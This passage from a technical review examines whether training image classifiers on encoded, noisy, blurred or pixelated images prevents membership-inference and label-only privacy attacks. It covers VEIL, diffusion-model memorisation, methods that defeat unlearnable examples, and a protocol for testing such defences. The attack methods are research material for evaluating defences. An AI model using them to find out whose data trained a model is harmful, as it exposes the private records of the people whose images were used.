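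In one experiment, the encoder reduced each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. A simple classifier had a test accuracy of 98.6% on these numbers and 92.4% on the original pixels. But the encoder had learned from the correct labels, so it had already done most of the classifying. It could also have memorised some of its training images.

Samuelson argues that nobody can recover the original record from so few numbers. That argument is convincing for exact copies, but it concerns only the first leak. The company's public contest, which IT Brief New Zealand covered in May 2026, also concerns only that leak, since it asks participants to reconstruct records from their encodings.

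In the membership tests, the attacker gets the encoded record, the second model's output for it, and examples whose membership is known. In one version, the attacker also knows the correct label. Samuelson ran the same tests on models with differential privacy.

| Dataset | VEIL, label known | VEIL, label unknown | Differential privacy, label known | Differential privacy, label unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
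| MNIST | +1.0 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Mammograms | +0.7 | −0.3 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

*Attack accuracy compared with guessing, in percentage points.*

Across eight datasets, including five without images, no attack on VEIL did better than guessing by a statistically significant margin. Two of the attacks on differentially private models did, on MNIST and on the mammograms.

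These results are weaker evidence for VEIL than they look. Samuelson didn't attack an unprotected version of the models, so the leak may have been small even without VEIL. On one non-image dataset, the attack on VEIL beat guessing by 6.4 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that the test was too small to rule out a considerable leak.

The tests also leave out the encoder, which Samuelson considers inaccessible to attackers because they would have to break into the owner's systems or query it without authorisation. But if the public service accepts ordinary images, every query passes through the encoder, and the label depends on whatever the encoder has memorised. An outsider can then test the encoder and the second model together without seeing any encodings.

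Samuelson acknowledges that VEIL leaves the predictions unprotected. For four of the eight VEIL models, an attacker who saw only the predictions could do significantly better than a baseline guess at inferring an attribute that the test treated as sensitive. Samuelson advises owners to restrict access to predictions separately.

### The missing label-only tests

None of these studies ran a label-only membership test on a model trained on encrypted or encoded images. The VEIL tests come closest, but their attacker sees the encoded record and may see confidence scores. For nearest-neighbour classifiers under a fixed key, encryption changes nothing because it preserves distances. For neural networks, nobody has measured whether encryption makes the second leak larger or smaller.

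The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A tester would train one network on plain images and another on encoded versions of the same images, then run the gap attack and either DHAttack or OSLO on both, with correctly encoded queries for the second. For a scheme like VEIL, the encoder must train on the members only, and the attack has to go through the whole service. The tester should also report the train-test gap for both networks, because the encoded network may leak less only because it learned less.

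## Adding noise to or altering the training images

A developer can permanently damage its training images instead of encrypting them, by adding noise, blurring them, averaging their pixels into large squares or blanking out parts of them. The developer then trains the classifier on the damaged copies. Users still submit ordinary photographs, so an outsider can run every label-only attack without having a key or knowing that the developer altered the training images.

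### What a damaged copy still gives away

The network trains only on the altered copy of an image, so it can't reveal anything about the original that the copy doesn't contain. If the developer blacks out the face in a photograph and deletes the original, no attack on the network can recover the face from that photograph.

Membership inference needs much less detail than a recognisable face. The attacker usually has the original image and only has to find out whether the network trained on an altered copy, so the copy needs just enough detail to distinguish one photograph from another. Pixelating a 32 by 32 colour image to a 4 by 4 grid leaves 48 numbers, three colour values for each square. Even with only four possible levels each, these numbers can form about $10^{29}$ patterns, so two different photographs will hardly ever match.

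A noisy image can also be traced to its original. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which here run from 0 to 1. Suppose two photographs differ by about 0.27 on a typical value, so the Euclidean distance between them is 15. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every value of one of them, a person who has both originals and the noisy copy can tell which original it came from with probability $\Phi(15/(2\sigma))$. At $\sigma = 3$, three times the whole pixel range, the copy looks like static, but this person is right 99.4% of the time.

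This calculation shows that an image can be meaningless to people and still contain plenty for a network to memorise. It doesn't prove that the classifier leaks training data, because a classifier's labels reveal far less than the noisy copy does.

A network's memory of an altered image is more useful to an attacker who has the original if the network treats the two similarly. Developers want it to do so, because a classifier trained on blurred photos of moles has to recognise moles in sharp ones. The attacker can also alter the candidate image before submitting it. Blurring and pixelation are fixed procedures, so an attacker who knows the settings can reproduce the exact altered image used in training. An attacker can't reproduce random noise but can submit many noisy copies.

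### Blurring and pixelation

In *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020) wanted to hide images from the company that trains the model. They asked 24 people to identify altered pictures and used the answers to choose how strong an alteration has to be. They didn't test membership inference on the finished model.

The simplest alterations gave poor protection even against someone who sees the stored images. A network trained on pixelated photographs from ten classes labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 73% for unaltered photographs. Raynal and colleagues blurred images and then mixed them in pairs, but a standard deblurring method undid much of the protection. It reduced the images' measured difference from the originals by 43% on average, to a level at which people could be expected to recognise the content. Adding noise or shuffling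 nearby pixels before mixing worked better. The network then labelled only 21% and 19% of images correctly, respectively, compared with 10% for guessing.

The developer makes new mixtures for every pass through the data, so each photograph appears in many of them. An attacker could try to match these copies by comparing every image in one pass with every image in the next. For the 22,800 training images that Raynal and colleagues used, this takes about 520 million comparisons, which a computer can manage, and the attack on InstaHide used a network trained to make such comparisons. Raynal and colleagues are therefore far too optimistic when they argue that an attacker can't match the copies because the number of comparisons would grow like $N!$ for $N$ images.

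### Membership tests on noisy images

Zhang, He and Lee (2018) ran the earliest test in this section, in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*. They added Gaussian noise to a random third of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 training image, once, before training. The noise had a standard deviation of 75 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker submitted the original images, read the confidence scores and used 100 shadow models to learn what scores training images tend to get.

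With 10,000 training images and no noise, the attack flagged nearly all members and 31% of non-members, for a balanced accuracy of about 84%. With noise in every training image, it flagged 44% of members and 26% of non-members, for a balanced accuracy of 59%. The classifier's test accuracy fell by at most five percentage points, so adding noise looks worthwhile.

But the attacker had trained the shadow models on clean images, so the attack was based on how a network responds to the exact images it was trained on. The target network had been trained on slightly different images. An attacker who knew about the defence would add the same kind of noise to the shadow models' training images and learn how such a network responds to the originals. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, the gap attack or any other label-only attack. The drop from 84% to 59% may therefore be due as much to the mismatch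 between the shadow models and the target as to any protection from the noise.

They also proposed defending against model inversion by adding a negative of each photograph to the training set (every value $p$ becomes $255 - p$) under the same person's name. The attack they tested searches over pixels for the image with the highest confidence score. Once the developer had added as many negatives as originals, the recovered faces were hardly recognisable. There is little reason to expect this defence to stop an attack that searches only among plausible faces, such as BREP-MI, because that attack would never produce a negative and the classifier still recognises the person's ordinary photographs as well as before.

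In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each pixel value by a random number. They draw new numbers at every training step, with mean 1 and standard deviation $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 1.8$, about 29% of the numbers are negative, so the damage to the images is severe. Their attack used confidence scores and a shadow model.

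| Noise $\kappa$ | AUC of the attack after 120 passes through the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% |
| 1.2 | 58.5% |
| 1.8 | 54.3% |

As the noise grows, both the leak and the network's accuracy shrink steadily. A simple network trained with $\kappa = 1.8$ classified only 49.88% of clean test images correctly. Stopping training early reduced the leak about as much as adding a lot of noise did. The attack's AUC was only 57.8% on a network trained without noise for 20 passes. Kolomyaki and colleagues didn't compare networks of equal accuracy, so their results can't separate the effect of the masks from the effect of learning less.

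It's also misleading to think that a network trained this way never meets the original. Take a linear model with weights $w$, an image $x$ with target value $y$, and random multipliers $c$. The average squared error over all possible masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x\circ c)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\kappa^2\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error on the original image. The second works like a weight penalty that is stronger for weights attached to bright pixels. Kolomyaki and colleagues proved an approximate version of this for a two-layer network. Adding fresh noise at every step is therefore a measure against overfitting, and it should give the same kind of protection as other such measures. Noise that the developer adds only once is different because it doesn't average out over training.

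### Recognising originals after training on altered copies

In *Membership Inference Attack in Face of Data Transformations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested more closely whether the memory carries over. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on 10,000 ordinary images and another on randomly rotated, shifted, recoloured and slightly noisy versions. They then attacked both networks using the original images.

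| Attack | Attacker sees | Trained on originals | Trained on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | labels | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| Label-only attack with many queries | labels | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| Loss threshold | scores | 80.5% | 72.5% |
| Attack on ten altered copies | scores | not tested | 73.8% |

*Attack accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.*

The second network, trained on altered versions of the images, had a test accuracy of 73%, so the gap attack's accuracy of 63.3% means that the network still classified more than 99% of the originals correctly. The alterations gave some protection and raised test accuracy from 69% to 73%. They lowered the accuracy of the loss-threshold attack by eight percentage points but that of the label-only attack by only 4.5, which left the two attacks almost equally accurate. A tester who had run only the loss-threshold attack would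 have overestimated how much the alterations protect against an attacker who sees only labels.

These alterations were mild, and each training pass used a new version of every image. The result doesn't rule out that a single, heavily damaged copy of each image would give better protection.

Chen and colleagues also studied the reverse case, in which the network was trained on the original images and the attacker has only altered copies. Moderate JPEG compression lowered the label-only attack's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.6%, the heaviest compression lowered it to 53.0%, and random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered it to 59.3%. A score-based attack that first searched for a way to undo the rotation was right 77.1% of the time.

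Label-only attackers can also adapt, by tuning their threshold on noisy copies of the images. Against a network defended with MemGuard, which doesn't change the predicted labels, this raised accuracy on noisy copies from the standard attack's 65.3% to 71.5%.

### Diffusion models trained on damaged images

The heaviest damage appears in research on diffusion models. These return no class labels, so this evidence bears on classifiers only indirectly.

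Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 1,000 photographs of faces. Their attacker adds a known amount of noise to a candidate image, uses the model to predict that noise, and calls the image a member of the training set if the error is small. This requires access to the model's loss, which is more than labels or scores provide. At step 600 of 1,000, a person can't make out the noisy faces, but the attack was right 81.15% of the time. It found 43 members with one false alarm. By step 800, it was right only 52.8% of the time.

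Hu and Pang's experiment doesn't quite establish their conclusion that models trained on perturbed data can still leak. The same network had also trained on nearly clean versions of every face, and what it memorised from those may have revealed the members at step 600. The training set was also tiny, at 1,000 faces. With 30,000 faces, the share of members found at step 200 dropped from 100% to about 15%, at a false-positive rate of 10%.

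Other researchers train without any clean images. In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with 90% of the pixels missing. They also hid some of the remaining pixels and trained the network to fill those in. Because the network has no way to distinguish the new gaps from the old ones, it has to learn to fill in both. They argue that such a model is less likely to memorise individual images because it is never trained on a clean one.

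Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, do something similar with noise. Let $y$ be the stored image, which is the original $x$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma_n$. The computer adds more noise until the total reaches $\sigma_t$ and trains the network to predict $y$ from the result, $x_t$. With $\rho = \sigma_n^2/\sigma_t^2$, the best estimate of the original is then

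$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_t] - \rho\,x_t}{1-\rho}.$$

If $\sigma_n = 0.3$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, then $\rho = 0.25$. For a pixel with $x_t = 0.9$ and a predicted $y$ of 0.6, the estimate of the original value is 0.5. A network can therefore learn what clean images look like on average without receiving one. If it memorises a stored image, it memorises the noise too.

Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis used their method to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a large image generator, to a set of noisy images. The adapted model memorised less of the set, and the images it generated remained competitive in quality. They also found that ordinary diffusion models can restore some extremely corrupted training images almost perfectly.

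Learning fine detail from damaged images takes a lot of data. The formula works only at noise levels above $\sigma_n$. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) notes that training below that level without clean images makes the results worse unless the developer has a massive noisy dataset. A hospital with a few hundred scans does not have enough data for this.

### How much noise a guarantee needs

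A developer can also choose the noise so that every altered image satisfies differential privacy by itself. The guarantee then covers the company that stores the images, the trained network and all its labels, because nothing anyone later does with a noisy image can weaken it. (It doesn't cover the true labels stored with the images.)

The noise has to hide the largest possible difference between two images. That is the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, $\Delta = \sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The standard formula for Gaussian noise is

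$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

The formula applies to values of $\epsilon$ below 1. With $\epsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta = 0.00001$, the square root is about 4.84, so $\sigma$ is about 270. The original pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the noise added to each one has a standard deviation 270 times the full pixel range. Someone guessing whether such a noisy image was originally all black or all white would be right about 54% of the time.

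These images are too noisy to train on. Even averaging all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in a class would leave noise of about 3.8 times the pixel range on every pixel value. DP-SGD needs much less noise because it adds noise once to the combined gradient of a whole batch, whereas here each image needs enough noise to hide it on its own.

Pixelating the image first reduces the number of values to protect, but not by enough. A grid of 4 by 4 squares would need noise of about 34 times the range, and even a single grey value would need nearly five times. The developer could also promise less protection, such as hiding only differences of up to 0.1 per value, but that would still need noise of about 27 times the range.

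The noise in the experiments is far below this level. If Zhang and colleagues had added their noise to every value instead of a third of the pixels, a black and a white image would still have been 188 standard deviations apart. Noise that weak may make attacks harder, but it provides no useful guarantee.

### Unlearnable images

Some people alter their photographs for the opposite reason, so that they can post them online without strangers training a useful model on them. Unlearnable images contain changes too small to see, which lead a network to learn the wrong thing.

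In the best-known method, the protector trains a stand-in network $f_\theta$ and changes the images at the same time:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a small, bounded change to an image, $y$ is the image's class and $L$ is the loss. The protector looks for changes that make each image as easy as possible to classify. A network trained on the changed images learns to read the class from these changes and neglects the content. It then does well on its training images but badly on clean ones.

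Altering training images so that a classifier ignores their content could reduce leakage, since the classifier is then less likely to memorise them. But a developer can't use this method to protect a working classifier, because it is meant to ruin the classifier. Researchers therefore judge it by the classifier's accuracy on clean images, which doesn't measure whether the classifier reveals which images it was trained on.

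A membership test that uses clean images as non-members would greatly overstate the leak. Suppose a network correctly labels all its protected training images but only 18% of clean ones. The gap attack would then have a balanced accuracy of 91%, mostly because it detects the added changes. The non-members have to be protected images that the network didn't train on.

The protection is also fragile. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images. For about three passes through the data, the network learned the real content too, and its accuracy on clean images rose. Then its training accuracy rose sharply while its accuracy on clean images fell. Their countermeasure monitors how tightly the network's internal responses cluster by class, which is a sign that it has learned the shortcut. When the countermeasure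 detects this, it restores an earlier copy of the network and slows learning, starting with the early layers.

Someone with other photographs can clean the images instead. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, train a diffusion model on similar, unprotected images, which don't need labels. They add enough noise to a protected image to drown out the hidden changes, then use the model to remove the noise while keeping the result close to the protected image. Several rounds with a little noise worked better than one round with a lot. Anyone can then train on the cleaned images in the usual way. The method still worked when the unprotected images came from a rather different source.

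Ordinary pre-training can weaken this protection, even though it isn't designed to. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) adapted a pre-trained network to protected CIFAR-10 images. With one common protection, accuracy on clean images was 18.5% when they retrained every layer and 64.9% when they left the first two of four blocks unchanged. With another, it rose from 13.9% to 79.3%, compared with 90.5% when the same setup was trained on unprotected images. The early layers respond to natural shapes and textures, so they filter out much of the artificial signal. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a perturbation that imitates natural features, and it remained more effective in their tests.

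Anyone who relies on unlearnable images is therefore assuming that nobody will use a better countermeasure after the photographs are public. Such a countermeasure would let a network learn the photographs' content, and the network could then memorise them like any others.

### Testing a claim of protection

Any claim that altered training images prevent leakage can face the same test.

1. The tester assigns images to members and non-members at random, then alters both groups in the same way. Only the altered members go into training.
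2. The tester trains several protected networks, and several unprotected ones on the same members.
3. The tester brings both kinds to the same accuracy on ordinary test images. If the unprotected networks are more accurate, the tester can stop their training earlier or add a weight penalty.
4. The attacker knows the protection and trains the shadow models on images altered in the same way.
5. The tester queries each network with the originals and with the altered copies. If the alteration is random, the tester also submits many newly altered versions.
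6. The tester runs the gap attack, boundary search, DHAttack and OSLO, and sets all thresholds on separate images.
7. The tester reports the share of members found at a low false-positive rate, and how much it varies between networks.

The third step often decides the outcome. Suppose a protected network correctly classifies 70% of the original training images and 65% of new ones, while an unprotected network reaches 100% and 80%. The gap attack's balanced accuracy is then 52.5% against the protected network and 60% against the unprotected one. But if stopping the unprotected network's training early gives 69% and 65%, the attack's balanced accuracy falls to 52%, so altering the images protects them no better than a shorter training run would.

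The fourth and fifth steps prevent a repeat of the 2018 experiment. He et al. likewise found that attacks on networks trained with random alterations improved when the attacker took those alterations into account. Querying with both the original images and the blurred copies also shows whether the protection depends on keeping the blur settings secret. If an attack works only on the blurred copies, an attacker who learns those settings can defeat the protection.

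In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences without formal guarantees, all with at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using score-based attacks that were adapted to each defence and concentrated on the most exposed images, they found about ten times as much leakage as a standard evaluation did.

They also trained a network with DP-SGD and tuned it to match the defences' accuracy, though it used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. This network leaked less than any of the five defences. None of the original papers had compared its defence with a DP-SGD network above 80% accuracy. A tester should include a tuned DP-SGD network in the second step, since it may protect the images better than altering them does.

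An average over all images can hide a serious privacy failure for one person. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular image was in the training set and nothing about the rest. With 25,000 training images, this raises the share identified by only 0.004 percentage points. They propose adding canaries, which are test images that resemble the most exposed images, including each one in training or leaving it out at random, and measuring the attack on these alone. The canaries must go through the same noise, blurring or masking as every other image. If the tester adds them unaltered, the test measures how well the network memorises unprotected images.
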